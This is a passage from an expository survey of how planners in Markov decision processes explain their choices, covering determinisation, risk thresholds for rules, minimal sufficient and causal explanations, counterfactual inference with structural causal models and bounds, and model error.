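The two versions would also lead to different answers when a user asks whether something was possible. In a family of travel problems from 2004, the version that kept only the likeliest outcome failed every time because the simplified problem had no solution. The version that kept all outcomes succeeded every time. An explainer built on the first version would have called the goal impossible, even though it had a correct and complete description of the problem. Keeping all outcomes avoids this error, because if no combination of outcomes leads to the goal, the goal really is impossible. But this kind of search can't distinguish an alternative that works nine times in ten from one that works once in a million.

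Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to characterise the problems on which determinisation fails, which they call probabilistically interesting. treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarises their conditions as follows:

- there is more than one path to the goal;
- the agent's choice, and not only luck, affects which path it takes;
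- there is a dead end that one action makes more likely than another, although the agent could still reach the goal after either action.

Routes A and B satisfy all three. So does Little and Thiebaux's example, in which a person is stuck on a roof after the ladder falls. They can call for help, which is sure to come, or climb down alone with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. If the planner keeps only the most likely outcome, or treats each outcome as a separate action and looks for the shortest plan, it recommends climbing.

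A third way of determinising handles the roof example correctly. It also makes each outcome a separate action, but gives it a weight of −log p, where p is its probability. Adding these weights along a trajectory is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total weight is the single most probable trajectory to the goal. Route A has a weight of −log 0.6, or about 0.51, and the safe route has a weight of 0. But the most probable trajectory does not always belong to the best policy. Suppose route B is closed and the robot can instead take route C, which leads to the goal by one of two side paths, each with probability 0.45. Route C succeeds with probability 0.9, but the method selects A because 0.6 is greater than 0.45.

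The condition about dead ends matters because a planner that keeps trying will usually reach the goal if there are none. If failing on route A only sent the robot back to the start, it would need 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 steps on average, the same as route B, so choosing A would be no worse. The planner's explanation can still be false in such a case. With a failure rate of 0.45, route A takes about 5.5 steps on average, but a planner that assumes the most likely outcome will still give A as the shortest route. The robot always arrives, so its success rate doesn't reveal the error.

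### An absolute rule and a small risk

In ShopWorld, the robot's rule against theft takes absolute priority over its errand. This works as intended when the shop is deterministic. But suppose one payment in a hundred is cancelled just as the robot passes through the exit, too late for it to respond. The robot is then outside with something it hasn't paid for, and has broken the rule.

| Policy | Expected thefts (priority 1) | Expected failed errands (priority 0) |
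|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0.01 | 0 |
| Leave empty-handed | 0 | 1 |

The planner compares the priority 1 column first, and 0 is less than 0.01, so the robot leaves empty-handed however much money it has. It would do the same if the till cancelled only one payment in a billion. The errand affects the decision only when two policies tie exactly on theft, and exact ties are rare when outcomes are random. If there were any risk of something falling unnoticed into the robot's basket on the way out, it would never leave the shop.

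In the deterministic shop, the robot could tell its owner that it didn't buy the glasses because buying them would have broken a more important rule. That answer is no longer true as stated, because 99 purchases in 100 break no rule. The explainer also needs an alternative trajectory to present as evidence. In the most likely one, the robot buys the glasses, brings them home and breaks no rule. This is better than what it did, but the system has no way to report that an alternative was better. If the explainer instead uses the trajectory with the cancelled payment, it presents a rare accident as what would have happened. (The 0.01 probability doesn't settle whether the payment would have gone through on this particular visit.) A correct answer would be that buying the glasses carried a 1% risk of theft, and that the robot's rules don't let it accept any such risk for an errand.

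Comparing expected violations turns the principle that an errand never justifies stealing into a ban on running any risk of stealing, which few owners would want. Someone who holds the principle can go shopping without inconsistency, because they object to stealing in order to get the errand done.

One remedy is to give both rules the same priority and weight their violations. If a theft counts as much as 50 failed errands, buying the glasses has an expected penalty of 0.5, against 1 for leaving without them, so the robot buys them. But it would also steal on purpose if that saved 51 errands. Any weight below 100 lets the robot buy the glasses, but also makes it steal on purpose when that saves enough errands.

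Another remedy keeps the strict ranking but ignores small risks. The designer sets a threshold, say 2%, and the planner looks for the policy that best completes the errand among those whose probability of theft is no higher than that. This lets the robot shop again, but the rule against theft gives no basis for choosing the threshold. The planner also treats all risks below the threshold as equal. If one till cancels 1% of payments and another 1.9%, the robot will use the less reliable till to gain the slightest advantage on its errand.

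Small risks also add up over repeated visits. If the risk of theft is 1% per visit, the probability of at least one theft in a hundred visits is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the 2% limit applied to the whole year instead of to each visit, the robot could go shopping only twice a year.

The most serious problem is that a limit on the total probability of theft doesn't distinguish accidental theft from intended theft. Suppose a shop's payments always go through, but its till is closed on one visit in a hundred. The policy "pay if the till is open, otherwise walk out with the glasses" leads to theft with probability 0.01, which is under the limit, and it completes the errand every time. The planner will prefer it to the honest policy of leaving without the glasses when the till is closed, which fails on one visit in a hundred. The designer can prevent this by applying the limit afresh at each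 decision. At a closed till, taking the glasses would then be certain theft, so the limit would forbid it. But the risks could again accumulate over many decisions, because each decision would have its own allowance.

With a threshold, the robot can no longer tell its owner that theft is ruled out, because its rule is now that the chance of theft must stay below 2%. An owner who hears only about a rule against stealing will wrongly think the robot never risks it.

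### Just enough to prove the choice was best

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, designed an explainer for stochastic models from the start. In their main example, a planner recommends two university electives in each of three terms, aiming for the student to pass six electives in at least three subject areas. Its probabilities come from the records of 14,000 undergraduates.

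Their method rests on another way of writing the value of a policy:

V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) · r(s).

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, and λ(s) is the occupancy frequency, the number of times the agent can expect to visit s if it starts in s₀. To keep explanations short, Khan and colleagues group states into scenarios, such as all the states in which the student has passed six electives by the final term. The system then fills in one of three sentence templates:

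1. This action is the only one likely to lead to the scenario about λ times, which is higher (or lower) than for any other action.
2. This action is likely to lead to the scenario about λ times, which is as high (or low) as for any other action.
3. This action is likely to lead to the scenario about λ times.

A true sentence of this kind can support the wrong action. Route A is the action most likely to bring the robot to its goal within three steps, and it is still the worse choice. Khan and colleagues therefore require an explanation to be sufficient, meaning that the facts in it prove the action optimal. To test this, they compute what the action would be worth if everything the explanation leaves out went as badly as possible:

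V_E = Σ λ · r (scenarios included) + Σ λ · r_min (scenarios left out),

where r_min is the lowest possible reward of the relevant kind. The explanation is sufficient if V_E is higher than Q(s₀, a) for every other action a. It is minimal if no smaller set of scenarios would do.

Suppose a delivery robot's best action is worth 10 points: 6 for delivering a parcel, 3 for saving its battery and 1 for finishing early. The worst possible score on each is zero, and the next best action is worth 8. The parcel alone guarantees 6 points, which is less than 8. The parcel and battery together guarantee 9, so the explanation needs to mention only those two. If the next best action were worth 9.5, the explanation would have to mention all three.

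Khan and colleagues found this pattern. In the course model, 134 explanations needed one scenario and 48 needed two. On average, the second-best action was worth 46% as much as the best when one scenario was enough and 81% as much when two were needed. Their second model decides when to prompt a person with dementia who is washing their hands, and its explanations are meant for the carer. None of its 382 explanations needed more than 6 of the 19 available terms.

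The proof is sound relative to the model, but the user sees only the templates, which can hide the comparison the proof depends on. The system uses the first template only if an action's frequency is at least twice that of the next best action. If only reaching the goal matters, one sentence is enough to prove route B optimal. But B's frequency of 1 is less than twice A's 0.6, so the system says that B is likely to reach the goal about once, "which is as high as any other action", and the user doesn't learn that B is optimal because it reaches the goal more often than A.

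The minimality condition also removes the worst outcomes from explanations. Including a scenario raises V_E by λ · (r − r_min), which is zero for the worst outcome, so a minimal explanation never has to include it. Khan and colleagues suggest that when an action is best because it avoids a dead end, this will be implicit in the explanation. But if the dead end carries the lowest reward, as one would expect, it won't appear there. Sometimes the user can infer the risk by subtraction. One sample explanation recommends two courses because they lead to completing all six electives "about 0.86 times", which leaves 0.14 for falling short. This is harder in the hand-washing model, where one explanation gives a frequency of 12.71 for not having to issue a prompt. The model runs for 100 steps, but the highest possible frequency is about 20 because the model discounts later steps.

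Khan and colleagues showed three of these explanations to each of 37 computer science students, giving 111 responses. The students said they could understand the explanation without further information in 59% of cases, that they believed it was accurate in 76%, and that it helped them decide in 71%. In 26 cases they initially disagreed with the recommendation, and in 9 of those the explanation changed their minds. The study doesn't show whether they were right to do so. When the students compared the system with human advisers, 57% found both explanations together most convincing, 32% preferred the adviser's alone, and 11% preferred the system's alone.

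In 69% of cases the students wanted more information, mainly because the model took no account of their interests, career plans or how difficult they found a course. No explanation drawn from the model could have covered these factors. Khan and colleagues' shorter account of the work, *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, acknowledges that their method can argue for an action given the model's probabilities and rewards, but cannot justify them.

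### What caused the choice

A proof that an action was best may not identify what made the planner choose it. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) looks for those causes using a structural causal model (SCM), in which each variable is a function of its causes. The SCM represents the planner's calculation. Its inputs are facts about the current state, or the rewards and transition probabilities, and its output is the chosen action. To find what caused the action, one changes the inputs and recalculates.

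They use a definition of cause that comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Let X be one or more of the variables and x their actual values. Then X = x is a weak cause of an event, such as the robot's choice of route B, if two conditions hold:

1. X = x is true and the event occurs.
2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and new values for X and W, such that (a) the event does not occur if both X and W take their new values, and (b) it still occurs if X keeps its actual value while any part of W changes, whichever of the remaining variables one holds at their actual values.

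A weak cause is an actual cause if no smaller part of it is also a weak cause. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the number of other variables that had to change.

On the original two routes, the trap probability of 0.4 is a cause of the choice of B. If it were 0.1, route A would be worth 6 points against B's 5, and the robot would take A. Nothing else has to change, so the responsibility is 1. If route A had two such traps, removing either one alone would still leave the robot choosing B because of the other. But if W contains the second trap and its new value is "removed", removing the first trap as well changes the choice to A, so the first trap counts as a cause with responsibility 1/2. Under a simpler test that changes one thing at a time, neither trap would count as a cause.

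Checking every combination takes too long in large models, so Nashed and colleagues developed MeanRESP, an algorithm that averages responsibility over many possible changes and can work from a random sample of them. They demonstrate it on a small robot that must turn left or right. If it goes left, it reaches a goal worth −50 with probability 0.6 and one worth 80 with probability 0.4. If it goes right, it reaches a goal worth 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise one worth −40. Small costs aside, going left is worth 2 points on average and going right about −39.

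Going left is clearly optimal, even though it usually ends at the worst of the four goals. A planner that kept only the most likely outcomes would compare −50 with −40 and go right.

When Nashed and colleagues use MeanRESP to look for causes among the rewards, it identifies the goals worth 80 and −40. The goal worth −50 is not a cause, because changing its reward to any other value in the permitted range of −100 to 100 would not have changed the decision. These causes correctly show what the choice depended on, but a user who heard only them would not learn that the robot was most likely to end up at the goal worth −50. Like the minimal explanations of Khan and colleagues, this explanation omits a risk because justifying the action doesn't require mentioning it.

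Nashed and colleagues also stress that their framework's explanations "do not and cannot explain action outcomes". A user can learn from them why the robot went left, but not why it then ended up at −50 instead of 80.

Nashed and colleagues showed 189 people clips of a simulated car on a motorway and, after each clip, asked them to rank seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four explanations came from the new framework and three from older methods, including that of Khan and colleagues. Participants preferred the causal explanation to the older one of the same type in every case. They ranked facts about the current situation, such as the right lane being empty, highest, and explanations based on rewards or transition probabilities lowest. Khan and colleagues' method came sixth, but Nashed and colleagues had put every explanation into the form "The car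 did this because ...", so participants did not see the method's original templates.

In a second study, 199 people rated single explanations on trust, understanding and necessity. Some were told they were passengers, and others that they could take control of the car. The two groups' ratings differed significantly only for explanations that referred to future states. Both studies recorded opinions and did not test whether an explanation helped people predict the car's behaviour or judge its risks.

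### Whether to mention the probability

Nashed and colleagues come close to Tim Miller's view that probabilities matter little in everyday explanations. Discussing an earlier system that reported how likely various events were, they write that people are not good at using such numbers. The low rankings for explanations based on transition probabilities fit this view. In the second study, however, among the people who could take control of the car, roughly as many strongly agreed as strongly disagreed that these explanations improved trust and understanding, and almost nobody was neutral.

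Some of the students who evaluated the course recommendations needed more information to understand an explanation. Most of these students asked either for the frequencies of other actions or for how the system had arrived at its probabilities, and a few asked for the sample size. Khan and colleagues attribute some of this curiosity to the students' training in computer science. But the templates leave out the frequencies of other actions, and without those frequencies the students couldn't check that the recommended courses were better.

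Miller's view is most plausible when the question is why something happened. If someone asks why the robot is stuck, telling them about the trap helps more than giving them the number 0.4. But the probability of getting stuck is part of the reason the robot chose route B, since it would have taken route A despite the trap if that probability had been 0.1. The explanation can state this probability without a decimal, as in "Route A leaves me stuck four times in ten."

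In the shop, leaving out the probability would mislead the owner. If the robot says only that buying the glasses might have broken a more important rule, the owner may reasonably conclude that the till is unreliable and send the robot to another shop. If it says that one payment in a hundred is cancelled, the owner can see that the risk is small and that the robot's priorities need changing.

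## What would have happened otherwise in a random environment

Suppose a robot can leave a building by either of two automatic doors, A and B, each of which opens half the time. It tries door A, which stays shut, and its owner asks whether door B would have opened.

The owner may want to know what usually follows from choosing B. B opens half the time, and researchers on causation call this an interventional claim, which does not depend on what happened that morning. Or the owner may want to know what would have followed from choosing B on this occasion, given that A stayed shut, which requires a counterfactual claim. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, point out that malpractice law relies on such claims, because a patient has to show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the doctor's lapse.

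The two claims are equivalent in a deterministic model, so the ShopWorld explainer did not need to distinguish them. They can differ when outcomes are random, and even a correct MDP may be enough to check only the first.

### Three ways to wire the doors

Each door opens when it has power. The electrician could have wired them in at least three ways:

- One supply feeds both doors and is on half the time. If A had no power, neither did B, so B would have stayed shut.
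- Each door has its own supply, and each supply is on half the time. A's failure reveals nothing about B, so B would have opened with probability 0.5.
- One supply is always on but feeds only one door at a time, chosen at random. If A had no power, B had it, so B would certainly have opened.

| Wiring | Both open | Only A opens | Only B opens | Neither opens | Chance that B would have opened, given that A stayed shut |
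|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supply for both | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Separate supplies | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One door at a time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Every value in between is possible too. If both doors have power with probability x, the answer is 1 − 2x, and x can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

The MDP is the same in all three cases because it contains only the probability that each door opens, which is 0.5 for both. More experience with the doors would not help the robot tell the cases apart either. It can try only one door at a time, and after ten thousand attempts at each it would still find that each opens about half the time. An engineer could find out more by opening the wall and inspecting the wiring, but the MDP doesn't include the wiring.

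### Hidden factors and the three steps

To answer the counterfactual question, we need a structural causal model (SCM). Nashed and colleagues used one to represent the planner's calculation, but here it has to represent the environment. It replaces the transition probabilities with a function

S′ = f(S, A, U),

where S is the current state, A the action, S′ the next state and U a hidden random factor, here the state of the power supply. Once U is fixed, nothing is left to chance. Counterfactual inference then takes three steps:

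1. Infer the hidden factors from what happened.
2. Change the action, leaving the hidden factors as they were.
3. Predict the result with the function f.

If both doors share one power supply, the first step shows that the power was off. The second step replaces A with B, and the third predicts that B stays shut. If the doors have separate supplies, the first step shows only that A's supply was off, so the predicted probability that B opens is still 0.5.

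Every MDP can be written as an SCM, usually in many ways, some of which give strange answers. Oberst and Sontag construct an example with four possible outcomes. Action a leads to them with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and action a′ with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The SCM draws a number U between 0 and 1, divides that range into one interval per outcome, and returns the outcome whose interval contains U. Suppose the agent took a and outcome 2 occurred, so U was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the SCM implies that a′ would have led to outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it implies outcome 4.

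The first answer is odd because a′ makes outcome 3 less likely than a does and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. But both orderings reproduce the MDP exactly, so no data from the MDP could show which is right.

### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred after action A. Under stability, outcome j could have occurred instead after action B only if

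P(j | B) / P(j | A) > P(i | B) / P(i | A).

For the outcome to change from i to j, the switch from A to B must raise the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. If it doesn't do so for any j, the outcome would still have been i.

They then propose an SCM that always meets this condition, the Gumbel-max model. For each possible next state s′ it draws a random number g(s′) from the Gumbel distribution, which one can do by computing −log(−log u) for a random u between 0 and 1. The next state is the one with the highest value of

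log P(s′ | s, a) + g(s′).

This procedure reproduces the transition probabilities of any MDP with a finite number of states. To estimate what would have happened under another action, one draws many sets of the numbers g, discards those that would not have produced the observed outcome, and runs the rest again with the other action. Because the numbers g stay the same, a different state can result only if its probability has risen relative to that of the state that occurred, so the model is stable.

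For the two doors, both ratios in the condition equal 1, so stability implies that B would also have stayed shut. Stability gives the same answer as if both doors shared a single supply, however they are actually wired.

Assuming stability also biases the answer in one direction. Suppose A opens 30% of the time and B 60%, and A stayed shut. The probability that B would have opened could be anything from 43% to 86%, depending on the causal model, and stability selects 43%. When there are only two outcomes, it always selects the causal model in which the choice of action matters least. A robot that relied on stability after a failure would therefore give the alternative the lowest chance of success that its probabilities allow, making its own choice easier to defend.

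### The best alternative with few changes

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, used the Gumbel-max model to explain outcomes that develop over many steps. Given the course of a patient's treatment, for example, their method looks for the best alternative sequence of actions that differs from the original in at most k actions.

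For each step, the method first computes counterfactual transition probabilities P̃, which take account of what happened to this patient at that step. It then works backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes still allowed. Then h(s, r, c) is the larger of

- R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c), where a is the action actually taken at that step, and
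- the highest value of R(s, b) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, b) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1) for any other action b.

The first option keeps the original action, and the second uses up one change. The result is a policy because the best changes may depend on what happens in the alternative history.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to data from a clinical trial in which 77 patients with depression received cognitive behavioural therapy. They left out four who had attended fewer than ten sessions. For each of the other 73, the data included the theme of every weekly session and the severity of the patient's symptoms. The MDP's states were five levels of severity, its actions were eleven session themes, and its reward was higher for lower severity.

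With three changes allowed, the expected improvement was small for most patients but exceeded 3% for a fifth of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues infer that most therapists had chosen nearly the best themes. For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The changes suggested for this patient's therapy clustered in three sessions, the first just as the patient had begun to get worse. They consistently replaced work on changing patterns of thought with behavioural activation. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because patients with severe symptoms find it very hard to change their patterns of thought.

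Such a result doesn't show that the therapist made a mistake, because the search uses information about each patient's luck that nobody had at the time. Tsirtsis and colleagues also say the usefulness of their explanations "crucially depends" on the structural causal model (SCM) they chose.

### Answers that depend on the description

The two-door example shows how much depends on that choice. Stability gave a probability of 0 for B because the model had only two outcomes, "outside" and "still inside". A programmer could just as well have recorded where the robot ends up, with "stuck at A" and "stuck at B" as separate states.

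The Gumbel-max model then draws three numbers, for "outside", "stuck at A" and "stuck at B". Their six possible orders are equally likely. Since A stayed shut, the number for "stuck at A" must be higher than the number for "outside", which leaves three orders. "Outside" is higher than "stuck at B" in only one of these, so the probability that B would have opened is now 1/3. If the doors also lead to different streets, the two actions have no outcome in common. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues prove in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that the Gumbel-max answer then equals the ordinary probability, which is 1/2 here. The doors and their wiring are the same in all three versions.

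Kazemi and colleagues point out that over a long history, the alternative often moves away from the real one into states whose possible successors don't overlap with those of the real state at that step. From then on, the Gumbel-max model gives ordinary interventional probabilities, although the user believes the answers are about this particular patient. Their method restricts the search to alternatives that stay under the influence of what happened, and still finds optimal or nearly optimal ones. But a lack of shared outcomes makes the observation uninformative only under the Gumbel-max model. If one supply feeds one door at a time and door A fails, door B must have had power, even if the two doors lead to different streets.

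*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives another example of an odd result. State 0 leads to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the process moves to state 1. The user asks what would have happened from a different starting point, which leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. States 0 and 2 were equally likely in the observed step and neither occurred, so the observation seems to give no reason to favour either. The Gumbel-max model nevertheless changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65.

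Stability can also conflict with what experts know. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) considers a treatment that changes the probabilities of a bad, better and best outcome from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone. If an untreated patient had the better outcome, stability still allows the possibility that treatment would have led to the bad one, because the probability of the bad outcome has risen relative to that of the better one. The same paper shows that the Gumbel-max model isn't the only stable SCM, so accepting stability is not a reason to accept Gumbel-max answers in particular.

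The choice of structural causal model (SCM) also affects which agents are held responsible for an outcome. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study how to divide responsibility among several agents, and warn that this choice can significantly change which actions count as causes.

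### Bounds over every compatible causal model

Instead of choosing one SCM, Lally and colleagues compute the lowest and highest answers that any SCM compatible with the MDP could give. They treat each value u of the hidden factor as a complete table that lists the next state for every state and action. For the two doors there are four such tables: both open, only A opens, only B opens, and neither opens. An SCM assigns a probability θ(u) to each table. The counterfactual probability is

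Σ θ(u) / P(what happened),

where the sum runs over the tables that produce both what happened and the outcome the user asks about. The method finds the smallest and largest values of this expression, subject to the condition that the θ(u) add up to the MDP's probability for every transition.

With n states and m actions there are n^(nm) tables, or 10²⁰ for ten states and two actions, so a direct search is hopeless. Lally and colleagues prove that the answer reduces to short formulas. Let q be the probability of what actually happened, given the action taken, and p the ordinary probability of the outcome asked about, given the alternative. With no further assumptions, the bounds are

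lower = max(0, (p + q − 1) / q), upper = min(1, p / q).

The bounds run from 0 to 1 whenever p is at least q and at most 1 − q, which is possible only if q, the probability of what happened, is at most one half. Suppose a building has two lifts, each of which jams one day in ten, and we ask whether the other lift would have worked, so p = 0.9. If the robot's lift worked, then q = 0.9, and the other would have worked with a probability of at least 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%. If the robot's lift jammed, then q = 0.1 and the bounds are 0 and 1. People tend to ask what would have happened after something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the bounds are least informative. Wide bounds also compound over many steps.

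To narrow the bounds, Lally and colleagues assume counterfactual stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that seeing an outcome occur cannot make it less likely under the alternative, and seeing a possible outcome fail to occur cannot make it more likely. In their three-state example, stability alone leaves the bounds at 0 and 1, while adding monotonicity fixes the answers at 0.4 and 0.6, the ordinary probabilities.

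For the two doors, the effect of the assumptions depends on how the programmer described the outcomes.

| Outcomes in the model | Gumbel-max | Bounds with both assumptions | Bounds with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, still inside | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Outside, stuck at A, stuck at B | 1/3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Separate streets and separate doors | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Only the last column is safe for every wiring. In the first two rows, monotonicity rules out the supply that feeds one door at a time, because with that wiring A's failure makes it more likely that B would have opened. Lally and colleagues present the assumptions as reasonable defaults that an expert can remove where they don't hold, but someone who doesn't know the wiring cannot tell whether they hold.

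They tested the method on two small navigation problems (a grid and a frozen lake), a model of sepsis treatment and an aircraft control problem. They measured the average width of the bounds and how well an alternative policy would do under the least favourable compatible SCM. Their own policy maximises expected reward in that worst case.

| Environment | Average width, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions | Worst-case value, their policy | Worst-case value, Gumbel-max policy |
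|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, less random | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, more random | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

Their policy predictably did well on the criterion it was built for, but the size of the gap in sepsis shows how much a recommendation can depend on the choice of SCM. More surprisingly, the assumptions narrow the bounds only a little on average, although Lally and colleagues justify them by saying that the bounds can be trivial without them. However, these averages cover all transitions that could have occurred, and a user is likely to ask about the ones where the bounds are widest.

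A further experiment shows why a wrong SCM is hard to detect. Lally and colleagues used counterfactuals on histories from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do on average. Their bounds contained the true value, and the Gumbel-max estimate was also close to it. This is expected because Oberst and Sontag prove that counterfactual answers, averaged over everything that could have been observed, equal the interventional value. If both doors share one supply, B would have opened only on the mornings that A opened, and if one door opens at a time, B would have opened only on the mornings that A did not. Both cases average 0.5, so an SCM can give the right average and still be wrong about every morning.

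### When the probabilities are uncertain too

The bounds so far depend on knowing the MDP's probabilities exactly, but in practice people estimate them from a limited number of histories. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) give each transition probability an interval. They then calculate the smallest and largest counterfactual probabilities over every MDP within those intervals and every SCM compatible with each MDP. If the intervals contain the true MDP with 90% confidence, the resulting bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

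Suppose the robot knows only that each of the two lifts works between 85% and 95% of the time. If its own lift worked, the probability that the other would have worked is at least 0.70 / 0.85, or 82%, instead of 89%.

More data can remove the uncertainty from estimating probabilities, but not the uncertainty from not knowing the SCM. In the less random grid, the true value of the policy under study was 333. With exact probabilities, the average bounds on its counterfactual value were 249 and 387, so the gap due to not knowing the SCM alone was 138. The gap was 215 with probabilities estimated from 10,000 histories and 148 with a million.

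Lally and colleagues use these bounds to revise the search that Tsirtsis and colleagues introduced. They look for the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected reward above a chosen threshold under every compatible model. In one history from the grid, the robot ended up in a fire. Changing one action avoided the fire in most of the alternative histories, but none reached the goal. Changing two actions led to the goal in over 60% of them. The Gumbel-max method often underestimated how many changes were needed, especially in the less random grid and the aircraft problem. A robot using that method might tell its owner that one different action would have been enough when that is true only under the SCM it assumed.

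The intervals allow for errors in the probabilities, but not for missing states. Oberst and Sontag had earlier simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, hidden the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from a model, and used that model to learn a treatment policy. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the one used to treat the patients, although it was much worse, and the counterfactuals were just as optimistic. According to the model, 10% of the patients had died but would most likely have lived under the new policy. One simulated patient's record showed why. The new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge because the other vital signs were normal. The counterfactual was false, but it helped expose the error because someone could check it against a particular patient's record.

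### If nothing hidden decides the outcome

Every SCM for the doors assumes that some hidden factor had already determined whether B would open. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the standard theory of SCMs, views randomness in general this way and holds that probabilities express our ignorance of the details. The statistician Philip Dawid objects that in many cases no such factor exists, and concludes that counterfactuals are meaningless in those cases.

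Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid that one shouldn't invent hidden factors, but thinks counterfactuals still make sense without them. If a model includes every real cause and the outcome is still random, what happened after A gives no information about what would have happened after B. The probability that B would have opened is therefore still the ordinary 0.5.

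*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) applies this to programs that generate text by random sampling. To find out what such a program might have answered to a different question, one simply asks it that question. Beckers regards stability as a bias towards the actual outcome, useful for some purposes but unhelpful in explanations, which often look for a small change that would have made a large difference.

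This gives a planner a principled reason to answer "half the time", but only if its model is complete. Beckers accepts that completeness is hard to establish outside systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. An MDP with two probabilities of 0.5 is complete if each door has its own irreducibly random mechanism, but incomplete if the doors share a power supply. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) offers a practical way to work when completeness is uncertain, by fitting the causal model once and then trying different assumptions about counterfactuals on it.

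### Answering "Would B have worked?"

A planner can sometimes give a definite answer if its probabilities are correct. When the alternative has only one possible outcome, p is 1 or 0, and both bounds equal p. For example, if the ramp always takes three minutes, then on the day the lift jams, the robot can say that the ramp would have taken three minutes.

If the action the planner actually took had only one possible outcome, then q = 1 and both bounds equal p. For example, when the shopping robot leaves empty-handed to avoid the 1% risk of a cancelled payment, the robot learns nothing about the till by leaving. It can therefore say that the payment would have had a 99% chance of going through on this visit, the same as on any other.

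When both actions are random, the planner should present the ordinary probability as what usually happens, separately from any claim about what would have happened on that occasion. If the bounds are narrow, it can add them, as with the lift that would have worked at least 89% of the time. If it assumes stability or separate causes to get a single figure, it should state that assumption in terms the listener can check. The robot at the doors could tell its owner: "Door B opens half the time. If it shares a power supply with door A, it would have stayed shut this morning too. I don't know how they are wired."

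## How much model error an optimality claim can survive

The robot prefers the lift to the ramp because its model puts the chance of a jam at 0.1. If the true chance is p, the lift takes 1 + 10p minutes on average, while the ramp takes three. The claim that the lift was optimal therefore holds even if the model's estimate is wrong, as long as p is below 0.2.

Such a break-even point is easy to find when only one number is uncertain, but a realistic model contains thousands of probabilities and may also have errors that don't involve probabilities.

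### Kinds of error

Researchers often measure a model's error by the total variation distance between what it predicts and what the environment does after a given action in a given state:

ε = ½ Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T̂(s, a, s′)|.

Here T is the environment's transition function, T̂ is the model's, and the sum is over all possible next states. The distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of probability the model puts on the wrong next states.

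| Error | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | The lift jams three times in ten, but one time in ten in the model | 0.2 |
| Deterministic model of a stochastic process | The lift jams one time in ten, but never in the model | 0.1 |
| Missing or extra effect | A door locks behind the robot, but stays unlocked in the model | 1 |
| Missing state variable | The lift jams all day on maintenance days, but the model has no record of which days those are | no single value |

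The distance is a poor guide to how much an error matters. Leaving out the lock gives the largest possible distance, because the model and the environment put all their probability on different states. But the error is harmless if the robot never has to come back through the door.

Hand-written planning models list what each action requires and what it changes, and these lists are prone to errors. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) lets the modeller mark preconditions and effects that an action might have. Each mark may be right or wrong, so ten marks represent 1,024 possible complete models. A missing state variable is harder to deal with, because the modeller has nothing to mark. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a search that adds missing variables to a model, trying the smallest changes first, until the model passes a test.

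### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the standard result on how errors in the transition probabilities affect a policy's value. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to determine how often an agent must try each action in an unfamiliar environment before it can rely on the model it is building.

The lemma assumes that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.9 and each step earns between 0 and 1 point, a policy can earn at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, so values range from 0 to 10.

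Suppose the model has the right rewards, and its transition probabilities are within a distance ε of the environment's for every state and action. In its usual modern form, the lemma states that

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γ · ε · (value range) / (1 − γ),

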